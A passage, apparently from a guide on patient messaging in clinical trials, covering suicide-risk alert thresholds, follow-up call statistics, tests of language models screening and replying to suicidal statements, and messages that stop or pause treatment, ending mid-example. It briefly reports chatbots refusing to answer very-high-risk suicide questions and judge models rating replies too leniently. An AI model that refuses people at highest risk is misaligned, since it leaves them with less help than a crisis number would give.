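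The alert threshold matters as much as the choice of scale. In *Brief Web-Based Psychological Intervention for Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese Adolescents*, a randomized trial, software alerted a psychiatrist when a participant scored 6 or more on the Chinese Beck scale. CAMPUS, a programme for Chinese university students, uses the same scale but sends an alert for any positive answer, according to its protocol, *Comprehensive artificial intelligence-assisted mental health program for university students in China (CAMPUS)* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A score of 4 would therefore lead to a prompt review in CAMPUS but no alert in the trial of adolescents.

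Differences in how answers are numbered can also cause missed alerts. *The effects of short video app–guided mindfulness meditation* describes alerts for item 9 answers of "3 or higher", meaning "more than half the days" or "nearly every day". The usual numbering starts at 0, which makes "more than half the days" a 2. The study presumably counted from 1, but a programmer who copied the rule into software that counts from 0 would miss participants who answered "more than half the days". Proofreading the message would not reveal the error, because no message would be sent for those participants.

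Participants also disclose suicidal thoughts in free text, such as a diary entry, a reply to a reminder or a conversation with a chatbot. A keyword search would find "suicide" but not "my family would manage better without me", which is one reason to try to screen the text with a language model. In the trial of Chinese adolescents, helpers without professional training supported the participants. If a participant expressed suicidal thoughts, the helper wrote down the exact words and passed them to the psychiatrist within two hours. Keeping the exact words is sensible because a summary can soften them.

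### From the alert to a clinical assessment

*Expanding first-line options for depression* (Sylvia, Busch and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for COMPARE, a US trial comparing yoga with a talking therapy for depression. Participants answer the Columbia screener online every six weeks. If someone answers yes to any of items 3 to 6, the software displays a fixed message with details of 988, the 24-hour US suicide and crisis line. The message also encourages the participant to contact a local healthcare provider and gives a phone number for the study's staff.

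A participant who reports a method, an intention, preparations or a recent attempt gets another message saying that a clinician will phone "within the next 24 business hours". The software alerts the staff at the same time. On the call, the clinician assesses the risk and offers support. If the participant is in immediate danger, staff call the emergency services first.

The promise in that message is ambiguous, because 24 business hours could mean the next working day or three working days of eight hours each. Someone who answers on a Friday evening could get the call on Monday or as late as Wednesday. The wording is easy to correct before the trial starts.

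CAMPUS puts more weight on the human response. Its protocol sends every alert to trained staff and a safety officer at the student's university for prompt review, and it sets three levels of response:

- If there is no current intent, workable plan or preparation, staff contact the student within 24 hours and a licensed professional completes an assessment within 48.
- If the student has an intent, a workable plan or preparations, or cannot stay safe, a psychiatrist or similarly qualified professional assesses her the same day, and someone stays in contact with her until they have settled what happens next.
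- If the danger is imminent, staff do not leave her alone, and they call the emergency services.

CAMPUS is also developing AI models to predict mental health problems from questionnaires, voice recordings and physical measurements. The protocol excludes their output from real-time safety decisions. A student's positive answer sets off the review, and a low predicted risk cannot cancel or delay it.

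During the assessment, the clinician typically asks about intent, plans, access to lethal means and earlier attempts. The clinician and participant may then write a short safety plan that lists the participant's warning signs, ways of coping, people to call and steps to put dangerous items out of reach. The investigator may also have to consider stopping the study drug if it could be causing the suicidal thoughts.

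A positive answer is not automatically a serious adverse event. Someone who joined a depression trial with occasional suicidal thoughts and still has them may have no new event to report. If the thoughts are new or clearly worse, the site would normally record an adverse event and then check whether it meets the legal criteria for seriousness. In COMPARE, the lead investigators or a safety monitor review serious events within 24 hours, and the team reports them promptly to the ethics committee and the data monitoring committee. An alert can therefore lead to a case report, but most of the information required for that report comes from the clinician's assessment.

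The two trials that Brenner and colleagues describe used a similar sequence. Both tested ways to prevent suicide, one among 279 US Navy sailors and the other among 69 veterans with depression or suicidal thoughts. Both used REDCap, a widely available program for research questionnaires and databases.

| Trial | Answers that set off an alert | Automatic message to the participant | Human response |
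|---|---|---|---|
| COMPARE | Columbia items 3 to 6 | 988, advice to contact a provider, staff phone number | Clinician phones "within the next 24 business hours" |
| Sailors | Item 9 score of 2 or 3, certain Beck answers of 2, or Columbia items 3 to 6 | Crisis line, military support services and the participant's own provider | Licensed clinician phones; staff check answers on business days |
| Veterans | Item 9 score of 2 or 3, or a Beck answer of 2 | None described | Licensed clinician reviews the answers on business days and decides whether to phone |
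| CAMPUS | Any positive Beck answer | None described | Prompt review, then contact within 24 hours or sooner |

Protocols also differ on when to stop contacting a participant. *Measuring Mental Health in 2 Brazilian University Centers* (Di Santi, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) describes a student survey, rather than a trial, that uses the same kind of alert. If a student does not answer the health team's call, the team phones again every day for three days. If the student declines care, the researchers record the refusal and stop monitoring. This respects the student's choice, but it means a refusal given in a bad moment ends the contact.

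### Alerts, calls and people never reached

Brenner and colleagues report what happened after the alerts:

| | Sailors (279 participants) | Veterans (69 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 55 | 200 |
| Times that clinicians tried to make contact | 55 | 125 |
| Contact made | 38 (69%) | 89 (71%) |
| Never reached | 17 (31%) | 36 (29%) |
| Raised risk found, among those reached | 18 of 38 | 6 of 89 |

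The rows for contact count episodes, and each episode could involve up to three calls. One person could have several episodes, so the 36 failures among the veterans may represent far fewer than 36 people. The sailors' 55 episodes include one for a sailor whose answers were below the threshold but whose earlier answers had worried the clinician. They exclude one alert that the clinician judged did not need a call.

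In both trials, close to a third of the episodes ended without a conversation. Clinicians tried to reach the participant three times in 16 of the sailors' 17 such episodes, but only once in 30 of the veterans' 36. They sometimes did not call again because they had other information that made it seem unnecessary, or because the voicemail was full and the scores did not suggest imminent risk. Brenner and colleagues do not report suicide attempts during the trials, so their figures show that a research team can run such a system but not that it prevents harm.

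Nearly half of the sailors whom clinicians reached had a raised risk, compared with about 7% of the veterans' episodes, although the veterans had joined because of depression or suicidal thoughts. The trials defined their risk levels differently, which may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that the same veterans set off alerts week after week. If the first call found low risk, clinicians treated the veteran's answers as a personal baseline and generally called again only if the scores rose, which is why 75 of the 200 alerts led to no call. This avoids many unnecessary calls, but it relies on the clinician noticing when a person is getting worse even though their scores have not changed.

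A study of Sona, an AI chatbot for mental wellbeing, suggests that faster calls are not enough to reach more people. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of the chatbot's safety procedure in two groups of US adults. Any answer above 0 on item 9 brought up a fixed message with the 988 number and alerted a team of counsellors on the messaging service Slack. The study comes from Digital Therapeutics, which appears to make the chatbot.

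In the first group, 81 of 624 people (13%) gave such an answer. The counsellors started calling after 11 minutes on average, and half of the calls began within about five and a half minutes. They reached only 25 of the 81 and emailed crisis resources to the other 56, two of whom acknowledged the email. The second group included only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Over 30 days, 172 of the 650 set off an alert, and the counsellors reached 73 of them. The average delay was again about 11 minutes, but the team could calculate it for only 91 of the 284 alerts.

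Glasner and colleagues therefore count 69% of the alerted people in the first group and 58% in the second as never reached. The figures for the sailors and veterans are for episodes rather than people, so they are not directly comparable. Glasner's participants had also signed up through websites that pay people to take part in research, and may have been reluctant to answer an unknown number. A trial whose nurses have met the participants would probably reach more of them.

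The change between the groups is still useful. In the second, the counsellors could also assess people by text message, and 28 of their 98 successful contacts came that way. One of these was with the only person in the study whom they found to be in acute danger. This participant had set off an alert on joining and had not responded to calls, emails or texts. After a second alert a month later, the participant again did not answer the phone but replied to a text, disclosing current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The counsellor could not reach the participant's emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for help. The service arranged for the police to visit. The participant denied any suicidal intent to the officers and was not taken to hospital, and the crisis service followed up.

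### Staffing the calls

An alert system creates follow-up work. Suppose a trial receives 500 questionnaires a week and 6% contain an answer above the threshold. Someone then has to call 30 people each week.

The numbers in Brenner and colleagues' paper imply that clinicians made about 2.1 attempts per episode with the sailors and 1.2 with the veterans, so the invented trial would need between 37 and 63 calls a week to follow up with 30 people. If each alert takes half an hour, including checking the records and writing a note, the work comes to 15 hours a week. At the contact rates in those two trials, staff would speak to about 21 of the 30 people.

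The alert threshold affects staff workload more than anything else. If the trial sent an alert for any item 9 answer above 0, and 13% of answers qualified, as in Sona's first group, staff would have to call 65 people. At the second group's rate of 20.5%, they would have to call about 100. A team that can manage 30 calls properly might do worse with 100, even though the lower threshold seems safer.

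Alerts can also arrive when staff are away. If the 30 alerts arrive evenly through the week, eight or nine will come at a weekend. A participant who answers at six on Friday evening would wait 63 hours for staff who return at nine on Monday. The easiest remedy is to send the questionnaire when clinicians are at work. Sona's developers did this, and only 3 of the second group's 234 questionnaire alerts fell outside staffed hours. Free-text messages can't be scheduled, because people write them when they feel like it. Of the 50 alerts from conversations with the chatbot, eight came at a weekend.

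### How well language models recognise and answer suicidal statements

A language model could read what participants write and alert a clinician, or it could compose the reply. The evidence is better for the first use.

In the second Sona group, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 read each conversation after it ended and raised an alert if it found signs of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm. Glasner and colleagues also tested this arrangement on conversations that clinical experts had labelled for a separate benchmark. The model flagged all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 without any sign of a crisis. Because the benchmark had only 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts, the true detection rate could be as low as about 94%.

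The comparison left out the conversations in between, where the experts saw some warning signs but no confirmed crisis. Those are probably the hardest to classify. Clinicians also looked for missed cases among Sona's users and found none, but they read only the conversations of people who had already set off an alert, so they could not have found a suicidal person who had never set one off.

The 11 minutes do not include the time that the participant spent talking to the chatbot, because the model processed a conversation only after it ended. Sona had instructions to respond to disclosures and to ask a direct safety question when several indirect warning signs appeared together. Nobody read those replies before they went out. Glasner and colleagues call the system "human-in-the-loop", which fits the phone assessment, but by the CIOMS glossary's definitions the human was on the loop for everything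 the chatbot wrote.

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) tested replies on a larger scale. They took 2,046 messages from public collections of mental health conversations and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sort them by type of crisis. It labelled 380 as suicidal. Five models then answered each message three times, with no instructions or earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following rules that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness helped write.

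GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so much more often. Inappropriate and harmful replies were a particular problem for messages about suicide and self-harm. All five models handled indirect signs of risk poorly, relied on stock phrases and often misjudged the person's situation.

The scoring was rough. GPT-4o mini scored the replies and was also one of the five models tested. Its scores were within one point of a human expert's for 84% of replies, while two experts' scores were that close for 95%. A one-point difference can separate a harmful reply from a poor one. The models were small or fast versions from 2024 and 2025, and a trial would give its model detailed instructions. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes to expect than of how often a current, well-instructed model would make them.

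*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of older tests, found that chatbots matched clinical judgement fairly well when the risk was very low or very high but failed at the levels in between. In one study, McBain and colleagues asked each of three chatbots 30 questions 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. In another study, on veterans, the models rated the most urgent cases too low and the least urgent too high, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for everyone.

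This is a poor match for what trials need. In the 38 episodes where clinicians reached a sailor, they found no raised risk in 20, a raised risk in 18 and an imminent risk in none. A model in their place would have had to pick out the 18 even though none was an emergency, and the review suggests that chatbots were weakest at that. Refusing to answer people at the highest risk avoids bad advice, but it gives them less help than a fixed message and a phone number would.

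Models may also be too lenient when they judge replies. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* summarises a second study by McBain and colleagues, in which three models rated possible responses to people in 24 suicidal scenarios. The score measures distance from experts' ratings, so lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. GPT-4o scored 45.7, about the level of counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, close to the level of untrained school staff. All three tended to rate responses as more appropriate than the experts did. These models date from 2024, but if a second model used to approve replies had the same bias, it would let some bad ones through.

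Results like these are hard to compare because each team devised its own test. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at a shared test, an automated evaluation called VERA-MH. The researchers, some of whom work at the mental health company Spring Health, compared its ratings with clinicians' ratings.

### Supportive texts written in advance

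A fixed message can do more than give a phone number. "Caring texts", which grew out of earlier programmes that sent letters and postcards, are short, friendly messages that ask for nothing in return. *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* (Morgan, Bogic and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial for American Indian adults aged 18 to 34 at clinics in New Mexico and South Dakota. When the protocol appeared, one site was still enrolling and the trial had no results on suicidal behaviour.

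Half of the participants receive 28 to 30 texts over a year, in addition to their usual care. Software sends the texts daily for three days, then weekly, fortnightly and monthly, with extra ones for birthdays, seasons and personal anniversaries. Local people and clinic staff helped to write the messages, which include greetings in local languages and the name of the staff member who interviewed the participant at the start.

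The texts do not require a reply, but participants often send one, usually to express thanks or mild distress. Because friendly messages invite disclosures, a sponsor that sends them also has to plan for someone to read the replies. The platform records the replies, and staff enter any adverse event in a database that emails the safety team.

### A fixed message or a generated reply

An immediate fixed message reaches people at night and at weekends, costs almost nothing, and directs them to a crisis line staffed by people. It also reaches some people whom clinicians never do. All 81 people who set off alerts in the first Sona group received the pop-up, and 25 took the call. The message's effect is less certain, because Glasner and colleagues do not report how many people used the crisis line.

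Unlike a fixed reply, a generated one could respond to what the participant wrote, ask whether she is safe at the moment, and keep talking to her until a clinician takes over. Someone who describes a terrible week and gets a standard paragraph back may feel that nobody is listening. Several of the people the Sona team interviewed had expected only an automated response and were pleased when a person called.

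The danger is that participants will talk to the chatbot instead of answering a counsellor's call. In the first Sona group, 48 of the 56 people whom counsellors never reached kept talking to the chatbot, and had 444 further conversations. In the second, 55 of 99 did so. This may be a good sign, because people who might have cut off all contact kept using a system that could raise another alert. But some may have ignored the phone because the chatbot felt like enough. Glasner and colleagues caution that continued use does not show that a person was safe or had what they needed. Only a comparison between people with and without the chatbot could show whether it makes them less likely to answer.

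On this evidence, the fixed message is the better choice for the first response. Staff can check its few sentences thoroughly once, whereas each generated reply could contain a new error and be sent when nobody is there to notice. The argument for generated replies would be stronger if a trial showed that they led more people to accept a call from a clinician.

### How these messages can do harm

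**Missed risk in free text.** Tests show that older and smaller models can miss suicide risk in free text because they handle indirect statements poorly. The Sona results suggest that a strong model misses few clear cases. Infrequent questions can also delay detection, regardless of the model. COMPARE asks about suicidal thoughts every six weeks, so someone who becomes suicidal in week 7 may not see the question until week 12. Until then, staff would have to learn of the danger in some other way, such as from a remark to a therapist.

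**False reassurance.** A reply might tell a participant that suicidal thoughts are common and will pass when she has already collected tablets for an overdose. Chatbots gave harmful and inappropriate replies in the tests, but the messages came from data sets rather than trial participants, so harm to a participant is a reasonable inference, not an observed result. A fixed message can also give false reassurance. A participant who reads "A clinician will call you shortly" may not ring the crisis line herself, which is dangerous if the clinician is off until Monday.

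There were gaps in cover. Both REDCap trials checked answers only on business days, and 11 of the second Sona group's 284 alerts came at a weekend. Neither paper reports that anyone came to harm as a result. Sona's counsellors marked an alert with an eyes emoji to show that they were dealing with it, and the system sent reminders until someone had documented the outcome. Without the reminders, the emoji could make an alert look finished when a counsellor had only opened it.

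An unread alert can also cause a legal problem under the EU's 24-hour limit for telling the sponsor. If a participant writes on Friday night that she is in hospital after an overdose, and the site doesn't open the message until Monday, the site may have trouble arguing that it learned of the overdose only on Monday.

**An automated message may give a crisis line for the wrong country.** This harm is inferred rather than drawn from a reported case, but it is easy to foresee. A trial with sites in Ohio and Leeds might send everyone the American number, 988, which would not connect a participant in Leeds to a crisis line. Storing a separate number for each site solves most of the problem, though not for someone who is travelling. For the sailors and veterans, the researchers entered contact details and locations in REDCap beforehand so that they could send help in an emergency. If a model writes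 the reply, it may also give 988 to a British participant because the number is so common in its training text.

A husband or flatmate holding a participant's phone could see a text about suicidal thoughts on the locked screen. The participant may lose her privacy, and if she lives with a violent partner, the text may put her in danger. This risk, too, is inferred from how phones work, but trial teams do plan for similar problems. Morgan and colleagues gave each participant a card listing local sources of help and left the study's name off it to protect their privacy. A trial could likewise send a neutral text asking the participant to open the study's app, though this adds a step for someone who may not have the energy to take it.

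Staff who follow up many alerts and find no emergency may start to call later or less carefully. This is plausible because people doing visual searches miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), and 83 of 89 conversations with the veterans indicated low risk. The veterans' clinicians also skipped 75 alerts, but they did so under a deliberate rule, so this isn't evidence of fatigue. Brenner and colleagues raise a separate concern that frequent calls could affect participants and so alter the trial's results.

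**Untruthful answers.** A participant who disliked the first call can avoid a second by ticking 0. Some people have a reason to tick 0 from the start, because some trials, such as COMPARE, exclude people with active suicidal thoughts. The evidence that participants answer untruthfully is suggestive at best. Alerts among the veterans fell from 45 in week 1 to between 2 and 9 a week in weeks 6 to 14. In the first Sona group, 22 of the 47 people who answered item 9 again after a month scored 0. Both changes may well reflect people getting better, and the veterans' figures may also reflect people dropping out, but some participants could have learned that a positive answer leads to a call.

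The phone calls raise the same doubt. In the first Sona group, 22 people who had just given a positive answer on screen agreed to answer four more questions from a counsellor, and 15 said no to all four. Item 9 is worded more mildly than the counsellor's questions, which may explain the discrepancy. Some people may also find it easier to admit such thoughts on screen than to a stranger on the phone. Interviewees said the call surprised them, even those who remembered the notice that one might come, and one was uneasy about giving emergency contacts to an unexpected caller. Clearer warning should make the call less surprising, but it might also make some people more guarded in their answers.

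Any positive answer on the Beck scale in CAMPUS sets off an alert. The study's first university began recruiting in September 2025, but by 10 May 2026 no student had given a positive answer that called for individual review. Di Santi and colleagues cite an international survey of nearly 14,000 students in which about 23% reported suicidal thoughts. The two figures may cover different periods, few students may have enrolled in CAMPUS by then, and the study excludes students with a previous diagnosis of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. But students also have an obvious reason to deny suicidal thoughts, because they answer under their own names in a study that their university helps to run, and prompt review of alerts does not help a student who never sets one off.

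## Messages that stop or pause treatment

A participant who reads "stop taking your study tablets" can stop immediately, without speaking to anyone. Stopping may protect her from a harmful drug or deprive her of one she needs. Staff also use "stopped" for several different decisions, and what she must do next depends on which one they mean.

### Four decisions that sound alike

| Decision | Who decides | Who tells the participant | What she does next |
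|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one participant's doses | The investigator, following the trial's protocol | The investigator or site staff | Holds or reduces her doses, has any repeat tests, and restarts only when the site tells her to |
| End one participant's treatment | The investigator, or the participant herself | The investigator or site staff | Stops or tapers the drug, returns what is left, and comes to follow-up visits if she is willing |
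| Halt doses across the trial | Usually the sponsor, often on the data monitoring committee's advice | The investigator at each site | Stops or tapers as instructed, and moves to other treatment if she needs it |
| Put the trial on hold | The regulator | The investigator, after hearing from the sponsor | Comes off the drug, unless the regulator lets her continue |

The decisions in the first two rows are medical, so they belong to a doctor under E6(R3), the ICH guideline on good clinical practice. A participant can also stop treatment at any time without giving a reason.

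An AI-drafted message can easily present a pause in treatment as the end of it. Suppose a nurse writes "off drug, repeat liver tests Friday", and the model turns this into "your treatment in the study has ended". The participant might throw away her tablets and skip Friday's blood test, which was the purpose of the pause. Ending treatment is also different from leaving the trial. A participant who has stopped the drug may still need months of check-ups, and she could miss them if a message thanks her for having taken part.

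When a whole trial stops early "for any reason", ICH expects the investigator or the hospital to tell participants promptly and make sure they get appropriate treatment and follow-up. The sponsor normally knows participants only by code numbers, so it can't text them all itself. To text them, it would need a system that stores their phone numbers but hides those numbers from the sponsor's staff.

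If a model has to guess the reason for a halt and writes "for safety reasons", it will usually be wrong. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 367 trials at German and Californian university medical centres that ended early. Only 15 (4%) ended because of evidence of harm, while 177 (48%) ended because they had recruited too few people. Participants who read that safety was the reason would worry about a drug that may not have caused any harm, and some might refuse it later if their own doctors prescribed it.

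*Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines a clinical hold as an order from FDA to the sponsor. The order does not go to participants, so they have to hear about it through the sponsor and the site. FDA says on its clinical holds page that patients already in the study are expected to stop taking the drug unless FDA specifically permits them to continue for their safety. A single message telling everyone to stop could therefore be wrong for participants who need to stay on the drug.

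For all four decisions, the participant needs to get the message before her next dose. If she takes a tablet every morning, a decision made at six in the evening has to reach her within about 14 hours. If she gets a monthly injection, the site may have weeks to reach her, but skipping the next injection won't remove the drug already in her body.

### Stopping too late or too suddenly

A late message leaves people taking a drug after someone has good reason to think it is harming them. A message to stop can also harm people by making them stop a drug they need, or stop it faster than their bodies can tolerate. Doctors know this danger well from several groups of ordinary medicines.

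Corticosteroids, such as prednisolone, are the clearest example of drugs that can be dangerous to stop suddenly. The adrenal glands normally make a similar hormone, cortisol, but they make less of it during a long course of steroid tablets. When the patient stops taking the tablets, the glands may not recover in time. She can become exhausted, vomit and develop dangerously low blood pressure, and without treatment she could die. Doctors generally reduce the dose in steps if someone has taken steroids for more than a few weeks.

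Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea, anxiety, poor sleep and sensations like small electric shocks, often within days. Paroxetine and venlafaxine are more likely to cause these symptoms than fluoxetine, which leaves the body slowly. The depression may also return. In a trial, staff may mistake withdrawal symptoms for a relapse or for a side effect of whatever the participant takes next.

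Suddenly stopping beta-blockers, which slow the heart, can bring on chest pain or even a heart attack. The danger is greatest for people with coronary heart disease.

Messages cannot always tell participants to taper, because some harms leave no time for it. The woman whose skin turned yellow in the arthritis trial should stop the suspect drug at once rather than take a smaller dose for another week. For a new drug, there may also be little evidence about withdrawal, and a model asked for advice may apply the rule for an older drug that looks similar. Whether to taper or stop at once depends on both the drug and the harm, so a doctor has to decide before anyone drafts the message.

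Participants usually take other medicines too. Many people with arthritis, for example, take a low dose of prednisolone. If a message tells them to stop "your arthritis tablets", they may stop the prednisolone along with the study drug and become ill from withdrawal. The message has to identify the study drug in a way they will recognise, such as by the label on the bottle, and tell them to keep taking everything else.

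### Messages that reveal the treatment group

In a blinded trial, a message can reveal who is taking the drug even if it doesn't say so. If the sponsor tells only the people on the drug to stop, participants who hear nothing can work out that they are on placebo by talking to others who got the message. Sending everyone the same instruction avoids this, even when the drug needs tapering, because someone on placebo can follow the same schedule without harm.

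The choice is harder when only one dose is unsafe. The sponsor could pause treatment for everyone, including people on the safer dose, or contact only the affected group, some of whom will then learn what they were taking. Under ICH's guideline, investigators should be able to find out a participant's treatment without delay in an emergency, while the sponsor keeps other participants' assignments concealed. A participant's safety should come before a clean comparison of groups.

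A doctor can often tell a participant to stop taking their tablets without knowing which treatment they contain. But a model that has the participant's full record may add "your 20 mg dose" to a message meant to be the same for everyone, which could reveal their treatment group. It is therefore safest to leave the treatment group out of the material given to the model unless the message has to state it.

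### Acting before the ethics committee approves

An urgent safety measure can be taken before the ethics committee approves it. ICH's guideline limits this exception to changes needed to eliminate an immediate hazard to participants. An investigator who makes such a change should promptly inform the sponsor, then report the hazard and the change to the ethics committee and, where required, to the regulator. The sponsor also has to find out what caused the hazard and consider whether to amend the protocol.

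Suppose a second participant in the arthritis trial develops liver failure on a Saturday. Site staff can phone everyone that afternoon and tell them to stop the drug, although the committee does not meet until Thursday. They can reasonably ask people to come in for liver tests, since those could find damage early. An extra questionnaire for a research paper would have to wait for the committee, because it would not help remove the hazard. The exception also would not cover halting the trial because recruitment is slow.

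The exception removes the need to wait for the committee, but a doctor should still read any generated message before it goes out. Reading five sentences takes a minute, and a mistake in them could reach every participant at once.

### Rennes, January 2016

BIA 10-2474 was an experimental drug that the Portuguese company BIAL was testing in people for the first time. Biotrial, a French company that runs trials for others, gave it to healthy volunteers in Rennes. In January 2016, several volunteers who had taken 50 mg a day developed serious neurological problems, and one of them died. France's health minister ordered an official inquiry. The inspectors' report, *Enquete sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la realisation* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), reconstructs what happened after the first man fell ill.

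| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 10 January, about 18:30 | Other volunteers alert a member of staff to the man's condition |
| 20:23 | The on-call investigator asks for his transfer to hospital |
| 20:40 | The on-call investigator tells the doctor who will give the next morning's doses about the transfer |
| 21:28 | The hospital registers the man |
| Monday 11 January, 07:30 | The hospital calls the junior neurologist back |
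| About 07:55 | Biotrial's night doctor hands over and mentions that he refused to take the man back overnight |
| From 08:00 | The remaining volunteers in the group receive their sixth dose |
| About 09:00 | A Biotrial doctor phones the hospital for news |
| Afternoon | Biotrial and BIAL suspend the doses |

Before the sixth dose, Biotrial did not tell the other volunteers how the man was, or that its transfer letter had raised a possible link with the drug. Some of them already knew he had been unwell, because they had raised the alarm. Nobody asked the volunteers whether they still wanted to take part, although their information letter contained a promise to inform them of any significant new information that might affect their willingness to continue.

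Biotrial objected that it had no significant new medical information at eight o'clock, and that the hospital's doctors had a duty to keep it informed. It also argued that no law requires a new consent after every adverse event, and that someone must first establish whether the drug was responsible. The inspectors replied that Biotrial had no news because it had not asked, and that if it had phoned before the dose, it would have learned that the man had been in a worrying state all night and was getting worse. They added that even if his condition had been stable, Biotrial should have told the other participants about his admission and its possible link to the drug, then let them confirm or withdraw their consent.

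The inspectors' view is more convincing, at least on what the volunteers should have heard. At eight o'clock, Biotrial knew enough to tell them, "One of you went to hospital last night, the drug may be the cause, and we don't yet know how he is." Waiting for proof of cause also makes little sense when the next dose is minutes away and healthy volunteers would get no medical benefit from it.

AI played no part in this failure, and a drafting tool would probably not have prevented it, because there was no decision to report. Staff told the inspectors that they expected the man to come back and that nobody had considered whether to continue dosing. Biotrial had many written procedures, but the inspectors found none for this situation, and the protocol did not specify when to suspend doses within a group. A simple rule might have helped, such as withholding further doses after a participant is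 hospitalised with a possible drug reaction until an investigator has spoken to the hospital. Software could enforce that rule by blocking the release of the morning's doses.

Communication was still needed after dosing stopped. The rest of the group had taken another dose that morning, and the inspectors criticised Biotrial for not arranging to monitor them more closely, for example with repeated neurological examinations. The inspectors did not object to the delay in revealing who was on placebo. The remaining volunteers had shown no side effects in the preceding days, so monitoring all of them closely would have protected them without that information.

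On the evening of 15 January, the university hospital began phoning all 84 people who had received the drug in any part of the trial, starting with the 24 on the highest doses. It offered each of them a neurological consultation and a brain scan. By the end of the next day it had reached 66 and left messages asking the other 18 to call back, including four from the high-dose group. By 20 January two people had still not responded and one had declined, so officials had letters hand-delivered to them with police help. More than a fifth of the participants did not answer at first, even though the case was already a national emergency and a minister had announced a free helpline. Trial staff who send a stop message and get no reply should not assume that the participant has read it.

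### Trials halted by US funding orders in 2025

In January 2025 the US government ordered recipients of funding from USAID, its foreign aid agency, to stop work, including work on clinical trials. ASCP's *USAID Funding Pause Freezes Dozens Of Research Studies* (2025), which summarizes New York Times reporting, says that people around the world still had experimental drugs and products in their bodies when the order cut them off from the researchers monitoring them. Scientists had to choose between breaking the order to care for volunteers and leaving them to face possible side effects alone.

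One of these trials was testing placebo vaginal rings in South Africa, Zimbabwe and the US as part of MATRIX, a programme to develop new ways to prevent HIV. Women in the two African countries were still wearing the rings when the order arrived. GHTC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for global health research, reports that USAID refused a temporary waiver to continue the trial and the necessary follow-up. The researchers used their own institutions' resources to contact the women, remove the rings and provide follow-up care. *Are clinical trial participants in South Africa protected?* (Gray, 2025) also describes a ring study whose participants returned to the clinic to have their rings removed after USAID withdrew its funding.

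The rings contained no drug, so these women did not lose a treatment, but they still needed to know where to go, who would remove the ring, and why the trial had ended so suddenly. According to GHTC, the researchers had to counter rumours that the products were unsafe. If a clinic asks people to return at once to have a device removed and does not explain that the reason is financial, many will assume the device is dangerous.

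Evidence on the other USAID trials is incomplete. In *USAID-Funded Clinical Trials Affected by the Trump Administration's Stop-Work Order*, Zeldes, Dudzik and Steinbrook (2025) of the advocacy group Public Citizen identified 32 trials, with up to 94,150 participants, that the order had probably affected, and confirmed the effect on 13. Eight research teams answered their questions in full. One had obtained a humanitarian waiver to continue caring for people already enrolled. Another, which had provided food in schools, said crowds had tried to grab food because they feared the project would end, but no one was seriously injured.

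The other teams reported no safety problems, but most of the eight trials were just starting or already analysing their data, so few participants were at risk. The survey also did not cover what participants were told. Researchers were reluctant to talk, and none let Zeldes and colleagues name them. Teams in serious trouble may have had more reason to stay silent, so the problems could be worse than these answers suggest.

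On 5 March, more than five weeks after the order, South Africa's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, issued *Clinical Trials Conduct* (2025), a notice about everyone's responsibilities in such trials. That was too long for a woman wearing a ring to wait. Gray points to an existing SAHPRA guideline that advises researchers, when they first ask for consent, to discuss possible access to treatment after the trial where appropriate. A sponsor could use the same conversation to explain what would happen if funding ran out.

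The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also cut off grants that year. A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that 383 of 11,008 NIH-funded trials lost funding between 28 February and 15 August, as CIDRAP, a research centre's news service, reported. More than 74,000 people had enrolled in the interrupted trials, according to Axios' *NIH cuts impacted 74,000 clinical trial patients* (2025). Not all of them would have lost treatment midway, because more than a third of the 383 trials had already finished collecting data. In those trials, losing the grant would have harmed the research more than the participants' care.

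In one smaller trial, a stop message turned out to be premature. In Science News' *Clinical trials face uncertain futures amid Trump cuts*, the psychiatrist Lauren Osborne describes a New York trial in which doulas, who support women around childbirth, tried to prevent postnatal depression. In mid-March 2025, 21 new mothers heard that their free calls with a doula would end. About a week after the trial lost its funding, Osborne found money at Cornell to continue their care until six months after the birth, but some of the women still dropped out because of the uncertainty. Waiting a few days might have spared the women the first message, but Osborne could not have known that the money would come, and without the message they would have been waiting for calls that might never happen.

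AI caused none of these failures either. The researchers lacked money, permission and facts, and a model would not have had the missing facts. If someone had used a model on the first day to draft a message to the women with rings, the draft might well have included a promise of free removal at their usual clinic before anyone knew whether that clinic would be open.

### A faulty message and its correction

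The experiments on AI-drafted messages give only indirect evidence about instructions to stop or pause treatment. None of the four faults in the simulation by Biro and colleagues was a wrong instruction to stop or keep taking a medicine. Ghafouri's tests of AI checkers included tenfold overdoses, but in orders rather than messages to patients. Neither study shows how often a model would leave out a taper, or how often a doctor would notice the omission.

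Consider an invented trial that compares two daily doses of a new steroid tablet for arthritis, 10 mg and 20 mg. There are 60 people in each group. They know which dose they take, and all of them have taken it for at least two months. Two people on 20 mg develop serious infections. On a Friday afternoon the sponsor decides to pause that dose while the data monitoring committee looks at the cases. Someone pastes the decision into a drafting tool: "Pause 20 mg arm after two serious infections. 10 mg arm continues. Notify participants today." The model writes:

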